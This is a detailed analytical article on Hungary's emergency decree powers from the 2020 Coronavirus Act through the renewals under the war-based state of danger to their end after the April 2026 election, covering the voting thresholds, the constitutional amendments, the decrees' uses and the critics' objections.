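The government could already take the emergency measures listed in the Disaster Management Act of 2011. Section 2 of the Hungarian Parliament's *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus* (2020) let it go beyond that list. The government could now use decrees to suspend statutes, depart from their provisions and take "other extraordinary measures" to protect people's lives, health, property and rights, or the stability of the economy. It could do so only to prevent or control the epidemic and its harmful effects, and only as far as necessary and proportionate. But "harmful effects" included economic ones, so the purpose requirement excluded very little. According to the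 explanatory notes, the Act did not list the permitted measures because nobody could foresee which ones the epidemic would require.

Section 3 authorised the government to extend its emergency decrees until the end of the state of danger, and confirmed those it had already issued. Parliament could withdraw the authorisation earlier but, according to the notes, did not have to vote again to keep it in force.

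Section 4 required the government to report regularly on its measures at sittings of parliament. If parliament was not sitting, the government could report to the Speaker and the leaders of the party groups instead. The section set no frequency or required content for the reports, and no consequence if members found them unsatisfactory.

Section 5 allowed the president of the Constitutional Court to let it sit online and depart from its rules of procedure. Section 6 barred by-elections and referendums until after the state of danger, cancelled those already called, and postponed the effect of any local council's decision to dissolve itself. It did not affect the general election due in 2022, although several accounts at the time described it as a ban on all elections. The alliance had lost its two-thirds majority in 2015 by losing a single by-election. Section 6 removed that risk during the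 state of danger, but a vacancy in one of the alliance's own seats would still have left it one vote short of amending the constitution.

Section 8 left the repeal of the Act to parliament "upon the end of the period of state of danger". According to the notes, the government would first declare the danger over and parliament would then repeal the Act, so the Act would not expire automatically when the epidemic ended.

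### Which parts needed two-thirds

Section 9 of the Act lists its cardinal parts, which needed the votes of two-thirds of the members present. The other parts needed more than half. The state news agency reported that the legislation required a two-thirds majority, and Daily News Hungary wrote the same of the bill in *Opposition votes against deviating from house rules*, but this is true only of the cardinal parts.

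| Section | Subject | Majority of members present | Votes needed if 190 attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Decrees that override statutes | Two-thirds | 127 |
| 3 | Extension of decrees; withdrawal of the authorisation | More than half | 96 |
| 4 | Reports to parliament | More than half | 96 |
| 5 | Online sittings of the Constitutional Court | Two-thirds | 127 |
| 6(1) and 6(2) | Local council dissolutions; by-elections | Two-thirds | 127 |
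| 6(3) | Referendums | More than half | 96 |
| 8 | Repeal after the state of danger | More than half | 96 |
| 10 | New criminal offences | More than half | 96 |

The extension in section 3, which let the government keep its decrees in force indefinitely, did not require a two-thirds majority. Article 53 of the Fundamental Law required only parliament's authorisation, and the government did not list the section as cardinal when it submitted the bill. On 23 March, Orbán conceded that parliament could take these decisions by a simple majority.

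The government's 133 seats were enough to pass both section 2, which listed the permitted measures and needed a two-thirds majority, and section 3, which governed how long decrees stayed in force and needed only a simple majority. With every member present, a government with 110 seats could have passed section 3 without opposition support and kept its decrees in force without a time limit, but it would have needed 23 opposition votes to pass section 2.

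### Who could end the arrangement

Only the government could end the state of danger, because the Act gave parliament no power to do so. Yet Orbán told members that he wanted to let them decide when it ended, and Uitz, a sharp critic of his, also wrote that parliament could lift it at any time. In June 2020, parliament sought to end the emergency by passing a law that called on the government to end it, according to a Hungarian government announcement.

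Parliament could withdraw its authorisation for all decrees or for particular ones. The explanatory notes state that it could do so only from the sixteenth day after a decree's publication, because the constitution itself kept every decree in force for the first fifteen days. Orbán was therefore wrong, in the case of new decrees, to say that members could take back the authorisation "tomorrow morning".

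Even after withdrawal, the government could have kept issuing decrees for fifteen days at a time while the state of danger lasted, and section 2 would have let those decrees override statutes. Section 2 was cardinal, so repealing it would have taken two-thirds of the members present.

Suppose every member attends and all 66 members outside the alliance vote together. Withdrawal takes 100 votes, so 34 of the alliance's 133 members would have to join them. Repealing section 2 takes 133 votes, so 67 alliance members, just over half, would have to join.

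The Act changed what happened if parliament did not vote. Under Article 53, decrees lapsed unless a majority voted to extend them, whereas section 3 kept them in force unless a majority voted to stop them. The same party held the majority needed for either vote, but the government no longer had a deadline for putting its case to parliament. Members of the governing parties who had doubts would therefore have to start a revolt themselves, rather than ask for changes before a vote the government needed to hold.

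### The critics and the government's reply

Nearly 110,000 people signed a petition against the bill before it passed. In *Nem a korlátlan hatalom az orvosság* ("Unlimited power is not the cure", 2021), Amnesty International's Hungarian section argued that a state of danger remains subject to the constitution and that the bill did not meet the requirements for a special legal order.

The Council of Europe, the organisation responsible for the European Convention on Human Rights, also objected. Its secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, wrote to Orbán on 24 March that emergency measures must respect national constitutions and "the very essence of democratic principles". Its human rights commissioner, Dunja Mijatović, criticised the lack of safeguards and a clear end date. Orbán replied to the secretary general that if she could not help, she should "at least refrain from hindering our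 defensive efforts".

*Briefing from the Ministry of Justice* (2020), dated the day after the Act passed, gave the fullest defence of it. The Hungarian ministry pointed out that parliament was still sitting, the Constitutional Court was still working, and the general election would go ahead. It added that the government could take only necessary and proportionate measures against the epidemic, and that these would end with the state of danger. President Áder gave similar reasons for signing the Act. According to Index (2020), he said the authorisation was not indefinite, because it would end with the epidemic.

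Several of these points are correct, and some critics overstated their case. The emeritus law professor Stephen Pogány, in Social Europe's *The coronavirus and the 'quarantining' of Hungarian democracy*, expected parliament to stop sitting for the foreseeable future. It kept meeting and passing laws, many of them unrelated to the virus. Kim Lane Scheppele, an American scholar at Princeton who has followed Hungary's constitution for decades, told a Hungarian news site in April that Orbán could now govern alone without any control and that the country was a dictatorship. The think tank Századvég included her remark in a table of false claims about Hungary and answered it by quoting sections 3 and 8. Parliament did have the legal power to stop him under those sections, but whether it would use that power depended on his own party.

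The ministry's strongest claim was that the Act was the only emergency measure in Europe that extended a parliament's powers over the government. The Act did give Parliament an express right to withdraw its authorisation, but this was weaker than the power Parliament gave up. Before the Act, any decree lapsed after fifteen days unless Parliament voted to extend it.

The wording on necessity and proportionality needed an enforcer independent of the government. The governing majority had elected every judge on the Constitutional Court, and Uitz thought individuals were very unlikely to get a case there, partly because the ordinary courts were in emergency mode. Scheppele called the court "a reliable rubber stamp for Orbán", which Pogány thought slightly exaggerated.

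Parliamentary committees offer a better test of the claim that parliament kept its oversight. On 25 May the chair of the Welfare Committee proposed a briefing on the epidemic, including an outbreak at a Budapest hospital and the purchase of ventilators. The item had dropped off the agenda the week before. Minutes published by the Hungarian Parliament record that the Fidesz group asked by e-mail for the committee not to discuss it, and the committee agreed by nine votes to five. The government could report under section 4, and its MPs could also decide what committees asked about.

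Critics compared the Act with time-limited emergencies elsewhere, including in France and Romania. France's new law let the government declare a health emergency for two months, after which it had to return to parliament. Orbán replied only to the Romanian comparison. He said Romanian governments could already change laws by emergency decree in normal times, and that parliament could annul those decrees only after six months. Even if Romania was a poor model, his reply did not address the case for a time limit in Hungary.

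Uitz asked why a prime minister with a two-thirds majority wanted decree powers, since parliament would pass whatever he sent it. In her view, they let him keep the appearance of a working democracy while acting without effective control. An episode from 1 April supports her view. The government had proposed, in an ordinary bill, to put elected mayors under the supervision of disaster management committees that it appointed. The press reported the plan, people protested, and the government withdrew it. If the government had used a decree, the plan would have become law before anyone could protest against it.

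### The new offence of scaremongering

Hungary already punished people who spread false alarms at the site of a public danger, such as a fire or a flood, with up to three years in prison. Section 10 of the Act added a nationwide offense that applies during a special legal order. Anyone who tells a large audience something false, or misrepresents a true fact to them, faces one to five years in prison if the statement is capable of hindering the authorities' protective efforts. Prosecutors do not have to show that the statement had any effect.

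The same section made it a crime to obstruct quarantine or isolation measures. The maximum sentence was three years, rising to five if a group committed the offence and eight if someone died. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, warned of both offences in a statement quoted by ECRE, a European network of refugee organisations. ECRE itself called them tools to suppress the media and the public.

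The Ministry of Justice replied that the scaremongering offence covered only people who knew that what they said was false. It said that private conversations were exempt, as were opinions and forecasts, however critical. It argued that the older offence did not suit an epidemic, which has no single site. The explanatory notes also refer to statements the speaker knows to be false, but the text of the offence does not contain the word "knowingly". A court could require such knowledge by applying the general rules on intent.

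In Lázár's view, the law causes problems long before a court decides a case, because nobody can say in advance what "hindering" protection means or when a journalist has misrepresented a true fact. A police investigation is also frightening even if it ends in acquittal. Ministers had also used the word "fake" freely. On the day the Act passed, the justice minister, Judit Varga, told critics on Twitter to stop spreading fake news about it. In the debate a week earlier, Tímea Szabó of Dialogue had said that hospitals lacked masks and joked that she might go to jail for saying so.

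The Act added both new offences to the criminal code without an end date, so they would outlast the state of danger. According to the explanatory notes, Parliament meant the scaremongering offence to remain after the epidemic and to apply in every later special legal order. Parliament needed only a simple majority to create either offence.

### The decrees of spring 2020

The government began using its new power at once, and on 31 March it extended all its earlier emergency measures until the end of the state of danger. It issued 57 decrees, numbered 40 to 96, from 11 March to 10 April. Ordinary decrees share this numbering, so 57 is an upper limit on the emergency decrees among them.

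Decree 96, which created a student loan as part of the government's economic plan, shows how section 3 worked in practice. Its opening lines, printed in the official gazette, Magyar Közlöny (2020), cite section 3(1) as the authority for one clause. Since section 3(1) authorised only extensions, that clause presumably kept the decree in force beyond fifteen days. The government could apparently issue a decree and extend it in the same document.

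Some decrees caused serious disputes. Uitz objected to the army's growing role. In mid-March the military identified 139 essential companies and took over management in 84 of them. By the end of the month, a decree had placed 51 of the country's 108 hospitals under military commanders. Uitz acknowledged the public health emergency, but thought using uniformed forces on this scale without continuing parliamentary oversight should concern any constitutional system.

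Uitz also criticised a decree that introduced electronic trials in certain cases and judgments without a trial in others. The government had an obvious reason to change court procedure, since courts everywhere were trying to avoid crowded rooms. But judgment without trial affects the right to a fair hearing, and she argued that Hungary should have notified the Council of Europe that it was departing from the European Convention on Human Rights.

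The dispute over local government money was more openly political. The government set up an epidemic fund of 663 billion forints and required municipalities to contribute their vehicle tax, 34 billion forints in all. On 27 April, the Budget Committee was due to hear a briefing on municipal finances but faced a motion to drop it from the agenda. According to minutes published by the Hungarian Parliament, the speaker justifying the motion argued that everyone had to share the burden and that the contribution was about 1% of a municipality's budget. The speaker also called the opposition's concern about Göd disingenuous. Göd was an opposition-led town with a Samsung factory, where another dispute over the use of emergency powers had begun.

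The vehicle tax helped pay for the response to the epidemic, so the government could fit it within section 2. It is harder to say whether redirecting the tax was necessary and proportionate, because it supplied only about 5% of the fund and the same majority could have redirected it by statute. *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus* (2020), a short entry in Osservatorio sulle fonti, an Italian journal on sources of law, concludes that the government used its authorisation partly for controversial measures that should have gone through parliament.

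## Renewals of decree power, June 2020 to May 2026

The open-ended authorisation in the Coronavirus Act lasted less than three months. In June 2020 Parliament voted to end the emergency, but on the same day the governing majority gave the government new powers for epidemics. By November the government was ruling by decree again, and it continued for five and a half years. Every authorisation in that period had an end date. From November 2022 each extension also needed the votes of two-thirds of the members present, and the government obtained every extension without needing another party's votes.

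### What ended in June 2020 and what stayed

Parliament voted unanimously on 16 June 2020 to end the special legal order, according to Diplomacy & Trade's *State of Danger Replaced by Disease Control Preparedness* (2020). Two days later the government ended the state of danger, the repeal of the Coronavirus Act took effect, and about 150 emergency decrees lapsed. By-elections and referendums could resume. The fifteen-day limit on emergency decrees also returned, so the government would need a new authorisation to keep any decree longer in a future state of danger.

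The governing majority passed a second law that day, Act LVIII of 2020, which had more than 400 sections. Amnesty International Hungary's *Detailed analysis of the Transitional Act's provisions on special legal order* (2020) welcomed some provisions, such as a two-week quarantine for new prisoners, and did not object to online sittings of the Constitutional Court. It objected to the Act's changes to two older laws.

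The Coronavirus Act had let the government go beyond the measures listed in the Disaster Management Act of 2011, but only until the first emergency ended. Act LVIII copied this wider power into the Disaster Management Act almost word for word. The government had needed a two-thirds vote to get the power in March, but from June it would have it automatically whenever it declared a state of danger over an epidemic. Since the limits on emergency decrees belong in a cardinal act, a later parliament would need the votes of two-thirds of the members present to take the power away.

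The other was the Healthcare Act of 1997, which provides for a "state of medical crisis", an emergency under ordinary law, outside the special legal order. The government alone declares it, on a proposal that starts with the Chief Medical Officer. It lasts six months, and the government can extend it as often as it likes. Parliament does not vote on the declaration, the extensions or the decrees issued during the crisis. Under the new rules, those decrees could restrict travel, personal contact and public events, and could keep hospitals under the commanders appointed that spring.

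The government could now declare a medical crisis and issue decrees without a vote in parliament, so the size of its majority made no difference. In principle, these decrees could not override statutes, and any restriction of rights had to meet the ordinary tests of necessity and proportionality. Diplomacy & Trade therefore overstated the power a little when it wrote that the government could declare a health crisis whenever it thought fit and rule by decree. The government declared a medical crisis on 18 June 2020 and maintained it until 18 December 2022, mostly alongside a state of danger, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2024). The migration emergency that parliament had created by statute in 2015 was also still in force, and the government extended it again in March 2024.

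Act LVIII also turned many of the spring's emergency rules into ordinary law. A Hungarian Helsinki Committee overview sorts them into rules with a fixed end date, rules with none, and rules that apply only during a state of danger or a medical crisis. Putting a decree into a statute at least gives parliament a vote on it, though here members had to consider hundreds of sections at once.

### The second state of danger and its end dates

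The government declared a second state of danger on 3 November 2020, and a week later parliament authorised it to extend its decrees. The Hungarian National Assembly's *Act CIX of 2020* (2020) resembles the Coronavirus Act in most respects. The authorisation covered decrees that the government had not yet written, parliament could withdraw it, and by-elections and referendums were again ruled out. The preamble repeated the warning that parliament might be unable to sit. But under section 5 the whole Act expired on the ninetieth day after its publication, 8 February 2021.

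In March the Socialists had asked for a ninety-day limit, and Orbán had refused any deadline. Eight months later his majority adopted that limit, at little risk to itself. Only the provisions on elections were cardinal, so the authorisation needed votes from just over half of the members present, and the governing alliance had two-thirds of the seats.

The government easily got round the first deadline. On 29 January 2021 it issued two decrees. The first ended the state of danger on 8 February, and the second declared a new one from the same day and brought back 70 decrees that would otherwise have lapsed. Under Article 53, the new state of danger kept those decrees in force for another fifteen days, until 22 February, when Parliament passed a new authorisation, Act I of 2021.

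The sunset took effect, but the decrees stayed in force, including for two weeks without authorisation from parliament. Ackerman's scheme guards against this by lowering the threshold for a new declaration only gradually. Hungary's Fundamental Law required neither a waiting period nor a vote for a new declaration, so the government could apparently have repeated the manoeuvre every fifteen days.

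Parliament extended Act I three times. In May 2021 it moved the expiry date to the fifteenth day after the start of the autumn session. In September it moved the date to 31 December, and in December to 31 May 2022, which kept the decree power in place through the general election of 3 April. Each amendment kept the decrees in force as a group, so members did not vote on them one by one.

The end dates made some difference. The government had to bring a bill to parliament five times between November 2020 and December 2021, and the opposition could debate each one. The powers would also now lapse if parliament did nothing. Defeating an extension would still have taken 34 of the alliance's own members, as many as withdrawing the authorisation under the Coronavirus Act, but they now only had to vote against a bill that the government needed. The government received every extension it asked for.

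The ban on initiating national referendums ended in July 2021, and the government announced its own national referendum immediately afterwards. Local referendums remained banned before the 2022 election, officially because of the pandemic.

### The Ninth Amendment

In December 2020, during the second state of danger, parliament adopted the Ninth Amendment, which rewrote the emergency chapter of the constitution. The amendment replaced the six regimes of the special legal order with three: a state of war, a state of emergency and the state of danger. Parliament still had to declare a state of war or a state of emergency by two-thirds of all its members, but the amendment changed who would govern afterwards.

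Under the old rules, the National Defence Council took over in a war. Its members were the president, the Speaker, the prime minister, the ministers and the leaders of the parliamentary groups, including those of the opposition. In an armed revolt, the president issued the decrees. The Ninth Amendment gave the decree power to the government in every case. The opposition leaders could not have outvoted the rest of the council, but they would have been present for its decisions, however many seats the government had won. The amendment therefore removed one of the few emergency safeguards that a dominant party could not meet with its own votes.

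The Hungarian Helsinki Committee reports that the Venice Commission voiced concerns about the transfer of powers to the government. Mészáros went further in a study that the committee commissioned. According to the committee's summary, he thought the only purpose of the new rules was to give the government exclusive and effectively unlimited power in any exceptional situation. The rules on decrees support his view. But the same reform raised the number of votes needed to prolong a state of danger, which would have restrained any government with less than two-thirds of the seats.

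The new chapter was due to take effect on 1 July 2023. The Tenth Amendment brought the date forward to 1 November 2022 (Mészáros, 2023).

### From the pandemic to the war

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Hungary's state of danger was still based on the coronavirus, but the government used it to respond to the war. In *Government by Decree*, a study of every emergency decree from March 2020 to the end of 2024, Horváth (2026), of Ludovika University of Public Service in Budapest, counts 44 decrees in the three months after the invasion and finds that at least two-thirds of them dealt with the war. These covered housing, jobs and childcare for refugees, caps on fuel prices and restrictions on grain exports. Horváth does not dispute that such measures were legitimate, but objects that the government took them under powers that parliament had granted to fight a disease.

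The alliance won 135 of the 199 seats in April 2022, two more than it needed to amend the constitution. On 24 May the new parliament adopted the Tenth Amendment, which allowed the government to declare a state of danger because of an armed conflict, war or humanitarian catastrophe in a neighbouring country. The government did so the same day. Hungary was under two states of danger for the last week of May, and from 1 June only the one based on the war.

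The pandemic decrees should have lapsed with the emergency that justified them. The government kept 37 of them, and under a separate decree, their references to the pandemic also covered the war. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2023) found that 19 of the 37 dated from well before the invasion. One of these, from November 2020, gave public authorities more time to answer freedom of information requests.

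In June parliament passed another authorisation of the old type, Act VI of 2022, which let the government keep its war decrees in force beyond fifteen days. It expired on 1 November, when the new constitutional rules took effect.

### The rewritten article

Since 1 November 2022 the main rules for a state of danger have been as follows.

1. **Grounds.** The government may declare a state of danger because of an armed conflict, war or humanitarian catastrophe in a neighbouring country, or a serious incident that endangers life and property, "in particular a natural disaster or industrial accident".
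2. **Initial period.** The declaration lasts 30 days.
3. **Extension.** The government may extend it if parliament authorises this and the original cause still exists.
4. **Vote.** Each authorisation needs two-thirds of the members present, under Article 51(4) of the Fundamental Law.
5. **Maximum length.** Each authorisation may last up to 180 days, and parliament may grant any number of them. This limit is in section 82/A of Act XCIII of 2021, not in the constitution.
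6. **Decrees.** An emergency decree stays in force until the state of danger ends, unless the government or parliament repeals it earlier.

The words "in particular" leave the list of disasters open, so an epidemic can probably justify a state of danger, which was previously in question.

The fourth rule is a clear improvement on paper, because a simple majority had previously been enough to keep the decrees in force. Under it, a government with 110 seats would need 23 outside votes in a full chamber, but the actual government had 135 seats and needed none. The new threshold would mainly affect a later government with a smaller majority.

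In return, parliament lost its regular review of the decrees. Under the sixth rule, decrees no longer lapse after fifteen days, so the government doesn't have to ask parliament to renew them. Parliament had already given up that review in one authorising act after another, and now the constitution no longer provided for it. The Helsinki Committee proposed restoring the old requirement, with a vote on each decree, and halving the maximum extension to 90 days.

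### Fourteen authorisations

The government ended the war-based state of danger on 1 November 2022 and declared it again the same day to bring it under the new rules. Parliament then repeatedly authorised 180-day extensions. The last authorising bill was the Hungarian Government's *A szomszédos országban fennálló fegyveres konfliktus, illetve humanitárius katasztrófa magyarországi következményeinek elhárításáról* (2025) ("On averting the consequences in Hungary of an armed conflict or humanitarian catastrophe in a neighbouring country"), and its explanatory notes list the six earlier ones.

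The vote counts come from press reports: XpatLoop's *'State Of Emergency' Prolonged in Hungary* (2023) for May 2023, UNN's *Hungary extends state of emergency for 180 days amid war in Ukraine* for spring 2024, Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian Parliament again extends the state of emergency* for November 2024, and Telex's *Hungarian Parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025) for the last vote. The Helsinki Committee's timeline of the pandemic years gives no counts. A dash in the table means the count is missing. The thresholds refer to members present.

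| Vote | Length of authorisation | For and against | Threshold | Outside votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2020, Act XII | No end date; ended 18 June 2020 | 137–53 | More than half | None |
| 10 November 2020, Act CIX | 90 days, to 8 February 2021 | – | More than half | None |
| 22 February 2021, Act I | 90 days, to 22 May 2021 | – | More than half | None |
| 18 May 2021, Act XL | To the 15th day after the autumn session began | – | More than half | None |
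| 27 September 2021, Act CII | To 31 December 2021 | – | More than half | None |
| 14 December 2021, Act CXXX | To 31 May 2022 | – | More than half | None |
| June 2022, Act VI | To 1 November 2022 | – | More than half | None |
| November 2022, Act XLII | 180 days, to 29 May 2023 | – | Two-thirds | None |
| 3 May 2023, Act XI | 180 days, to 25 November 2023 | 132–58 | Two-thirds | None |
| Late 2023, Act LXXII | 180 days, to 23 May 2024 | – | Two-thirds | None |
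| Spring 2024, Act VIII | 180 days, to 19 November 2024 | 135–47 | Two-thirds | None |
| November 2024, Act LIV | 180 days, to 18 May 2025 | 130–49 | Two-thirds | None |
| 29 April 2025, Act XXVI | 180 days, to mid-November 2025 | – | Two-thirds | None |
| 21 October 2025 | 180 days, to 13 May 2026 | 127–56 | Two-thirds | None |

The change of threshold in November 2022 had no visible effect on the results. None of the four war-period votes with a known count had more than 135 yes votes, the number of seats the alliance had won, so the alliance could have supplied every yes vote itself.

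The government benefited because the rule counts only members present. Two-thirds of all members is 133 votes, and the yes side fell short of that in three of the four known counts. In October 2025 it had 127 votes, when two-thirds of the 183 members who voted was 122. If all 127 came from the alliance, and all 64 members outside it had attended and voted no, the government would have needed 128 votes and lost by one, though it would presumably have made sure that its missing members turned up. A rule based on all members would have required nearly full attendance from the alliance every six months.

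The higher threshold also gave dissenters inside the alliance more power. With all members present and everyone outside the alliance opposed, three of the alliance's 135 members could have defeated an extension by voting no. Under a simple majority, it would have taken 36. No such revolt took place, which suggests that party discipline mattered at least as much as the number of seats.

The government also did not have to explain much to win the votes. Horváth compared three of the authorising acts and found their texts, including the explanatory notes, almost identical. The reason, given in one sentence of the notes, was that the war and its consequences for asylum, the economy and energy "have not changed in the recent period". The October 2025 bill uses practically the same sentence. The government again asked for the maximum of 180 days and did not explain why ordinary legislation would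 not be enough.

The government justified the renewals by pointing out that the war was still going on. When parliament debated an extension in October 2024, a Justice Ministry state secretary said the government was responsible for judging whether an emergency existed. An opposition member replied that the war might last a thousand days or more, and that the government should look for a way to govern day to day without emergency decrees. Horváth agrees, and thinks parliament could have adopted permanent rules for the effects of the war. He adds that Ukraine was the only other European country to respond to the invasion by declaring a constitutional state of emergency.

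### What the government did with its decrees

Horváth counted 1,081 emergency decrees from March 2020 to the end of 2024, about a third of all government decrees in that time. He found that 455 of them departed from acts of parliament, with 769 departures in total, affecting 224 acts. The Electricity Act had the most departures, at 37. He found no decree that openly suspended an entire act.

Local media cited by Erkul Dayanc (2026), of the Turkish news agency Anadolu, put the number of emergency decrees for the war alone at more than 170. That is too low for the total issued, since the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) counts 203 emergency decrees in 2023 alone. It may be the number still in force when the emergency ended.

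Many decrees did deal with the pandemic or the war. Emergency decrees made up more than half of all government decrees in the first wave of the pandemic. Their share dropped as the virus receded, rose again after the invasion and fell below a fifth in 2024. Horváth concludes that the government's use of the power broadly followed the severity of events. He could see no connection to the pandemic or the war in at least a hundred decrees, roughly one in eleven. This is a cautious minimum, since he did not analyse all 1,081 in detail, and the law allowed decrees on almost anything that affected living conditions or the economy.

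Some of the war decrees were harmless but odd. In May 2023 the government cut value added tax on hop-on hop-off sightseeing buses from 27% to 5%. Other decrees fixed taxi fares in Budapest, gave the organisers of the August national holiday free use of public spaces for the fireworks, and allowed a Catholic diocese to fell trees on the building sites of its schools. A 13% charge on interest income raised money for the budget, so it was at least arguably a response to the economic effects of the war.

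Other decrees helped the government in disputes with its opponents. In February 2022, shortly before teachers' unions planned to strike, a pandemic decree required schools to provide so many services during a strike that an effective strike became impossible. The unions had been about to ask a court to set the minimum level of service, but the decree settled the question first. Unusually, the government published its reasons, which began with a complaint that left-wing unions had not gone on strike in 2010, when an earlier government took a month's salary from teachers, and included nothing about how the strike rules would help against the virus.

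In April 2023 a war decree let authorities and local councils hold public hearings without the public present. Residents of several towns had been using such hearings to protest against planned battery factories. In 2025 the government cited the war when it gave the justice minister access to police and secret service files on a human trafficking case in Budapest and permission to disclose details.

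The 2022 general election also took place under a state of danger. In January 2022 a decree lifted tax secrecy so that the tax authority could write to parents who were about to receive an unusually large refund. A week before the official campaign began, they received a letter signed by Orbán.

With two-thirds of the seats, the government could have passed nearly all of this as ordinary legislation. Decrees let it avoid debate and public consultation, and usually an explanation as well. Horváth found published reasons for only 10 of the 1,081 decrees, because a ministerial rule exempts emergency decrees from the duty to publish reasons. The exemption makes sense for a measure drafted overnight but is harder to defend for a decree about sightseeing buses.

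### Review by the courts and the European Commission

Parliament could repeal any decree by a simple majority, but the government held that majority. The remaining check was the Constitutional Court, which could annul a decree but had no deadline for doing so.

In 2020 the Constitutional Court declined to rule on at least three decrees because they had lapsed before it reached them. One changed labour law. Another concerned special economic zones. The government had introduced these zones that April, starting with one in Göd, where the council objected to Samsung's plans for a major investment. The government said the zone would protect 1,500 jobs and create 2,500. An official at the Ministry of Justice later said the government had not wanted to lose such a large investment in an economic downturn.

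The third decree gave public authorities 45 days to answer freedom of information requests. The court declined to review it in a decision dated 26 November 2020, one day after the government had issued a new decree that again extended the deadline. The government carried this new decree over into the war emergency eighteen months later. A court that takes months to review decrees, and reviews only those in force, can fail to review a rule that the government keeps reissuing.

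Horváth writes that the Constitutional Court has been restrained in other emergency cases too, and thinks it unrealistic to expect more from judges all elected by the governing majority. The Helsinki Committee proposed setting a short, fixed deadline for reviewing emergency decrees and letting anyone challenge them, as anyone could challenge any law before 2012. Parliament adopted neither proposal.

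Ordinary courts sometimes ruled against the government, but the government could override them by decree. After a court struck down a ministerial decision that limited journalists' access to hospitals, a February 2022 decree gave the government's pandemic taskforce full control over the matter.

The government had less influence over the EU's Court of Justice. In June 2023 the court ruled that Hungary was breaking EU law by making asylum seekers first submit a statement of intent at its embassy in Belgrade or Kyiv, a procedure that began during the first state of danger. The government extended the procedure in November 2024, this time indefinitely. According to the EU asylum agency (EUAA) notice *The Hungarian Parliament approved the government's request to extend the crisis situation*, the procedure stayed in place when parliament prolonged the state of danger in April 2025.

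The European Commission criticised the decrees in its yearly reports on the rule of law. In 2022 it noted that some of them were unrelated to the pandemic. In 2023 it said that the long use of emergency powers undermined legal certainty and interfered with businesses in the single market. In 2025 it recommended that Hungary limit emergency measures to "what is strictly necessary". It could not enforce the recommendations in these reports. The Commission did open legal proceedings over an April 2023 decree that released foreign people smugglers from prison if they left the country within 72 hours, but the case did not concern the emergency itself.

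### A second two-thirds vote

In 2025 parliament tightened the rules again through the Fifteenth Amendment. From 1 January 2026 the government needed a separate authorisation, also by two-thirds of the members present, before its decrees could override acts of parliament. Parliament could limit this authorisation to particular subjects, such as national defence or energy supply.

The act that extended the state of danger in October 2025 also granted the new authorisation, more than two months before the requirement took effect. The authorisation covered every subject the law allowed and lasted until the end of the state of danger. The same act confirmed all the emergency decrees that would be in force on 1 January. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) called the safeguard "largely illusory" while the government had a stable two-thirds majority. The government needed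 no outside votes for either the first authorisation or the second.

On 3 February 2026 the government used a decree to end lawsuits against itself. At least four municipalities, including Budapest, had sued over the "solidarity contribution", a tax that local councils pay to the central state. Opposition parties or independents ran all of these municipalities, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The decree terminated the pending cases for 2023 to 2025 and required the councils to pay in full. At least one judge postponed hearings in response.

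The October 2025 authorisation ran until 13 May 2026, a month after the next general election. Extending it again would have required the votes of two-thirds of the members present in the new parliament. The state of danger ended on 14 May under a new government.

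## The 2026 change of government and the new two-thirds majority

The Fidesz alliance lost the April 2026 general election while the state of danger was still in force. The centre-right Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than it needed to amend the constitution alone. Its leader, Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz member, became prime minister on 9 May. The state of danger ended five days later, and by mid-July the new majority had amended the constitution twice without needing other parties' votes.

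### The result of 12 April

Turnout was 79%, the highest since 1990. Most of the smaller opposition parties had withdrawn to avoid splitting the vote against the government. A split opposition vote had helped Fidesz in 2014.

| Party | List vote | Seats | Seat share | Seat share ÷ vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 53.2% | 141 | 70.9% | 1.33 |
| Fidesz alliance | 38.6% | 52 | 26.1% | 0.68 |
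| Mi Hazánk | 5.6% | 6 | 3.0% | 0.54 |

Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, calls the 2026 result a mirror image of 2022, when Fidesz won 68% of the seats with 54% of the vote. He blames Hungary's "immense" winner compensation, which adds a district winner's lead to the votes for their party's list.

That rule explains only a small part of the gap, most of which came from the 106 districts. Nationally, Tisza's district candidates received about 1.1 million more votes than those of the Fidesz alliance, so the leads added to Tisza's list came to at least that many. Without them, its share of the combined list totals would have been six or seven percentage points lower, and it would have won about six fewer of the 93 list seats. By this rough calculation, Tisza would have had about 135 seats, still enough for two-thirds.

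### How the state of danger ended

Parliament's last authorisation ran until 13 May. After the election, Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend the state of danger to 31 May to give his own government time to change the laws involved, according to the Slovak news site Topky. Tisza had criticised rule by decree, but every remaining emergency decree would lapse when the state of danger ended, including some that farmers and households relied on.

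The extension did not happen. On 9 May, the day it first sat, the new parliament passed a statute that made some emergency measures permanent. It kept the price caps on fuel and the limits on retailers' margins for certain goods, and still let farmers hit by frost, drought or African swine fever postpone loan repayments. It also lengthened the deadlines for energy subsidies in the cold months. The state of danger ended on 14 May, and Magyar wrote on X that "we are returning to normality", as Erkul Dayanc reported.

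The statute casts doubt on the old government's reasons for ruling by decree. That government had used emergency powers for years to regulate matters such as fuel prices and farm loans, yet parliament legislated on them within days of the deadline. Members can't have had long to examine the text, though, and the measures no longer lapse when an emergency ends.

The emergency ended because the election brought in a government willing to do without the power, and because the emergency would lapse on its end date unless extended. The two-thirds rule for extensions played no part, since Tisza had enough seats to meet it alone. The rule would have mattered if Fidesz had won a majority smaller than two-thirds. With 120 seats, for example, a re-elected Fidesz government would have needed 13 votes from other parties in a full chamber to keep its decrees in force after 13 May. Every government since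 the rule took effect in November 2022 has held at least two-thirds of the seats, so the rule has never really been tested.

### The migration emergency

The migration emergency, which is based on the 2015 legislation and has been in force since 2016, did not end in May. The government extends it without a vote in parliament, so no majority is required.

It was due to expire on 7 September 2026. On 4 September, Magyar announced in a video that the government would extend it to 31 December. His main reason was a crisis at Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast, where he said tens of thousands of people had tried to cross from Morocco in a single day after a ruling by Spain's Supreme Court. Origo's *Bejelentést tett Magyar Péter a migránsokról* (2026) quotes his statement, in which he argued that smugglers quickly exploit any gap in the law and that Hungary could not take the risk.

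He argued about what might happen in Hungary if the rules changed, and did not claim that large numbers of people were arriving. Ackerman's rule that only an actual attack can start an emergency was meant to exclude such arguments. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) objects that the conditions that could justify the emergency are absent.

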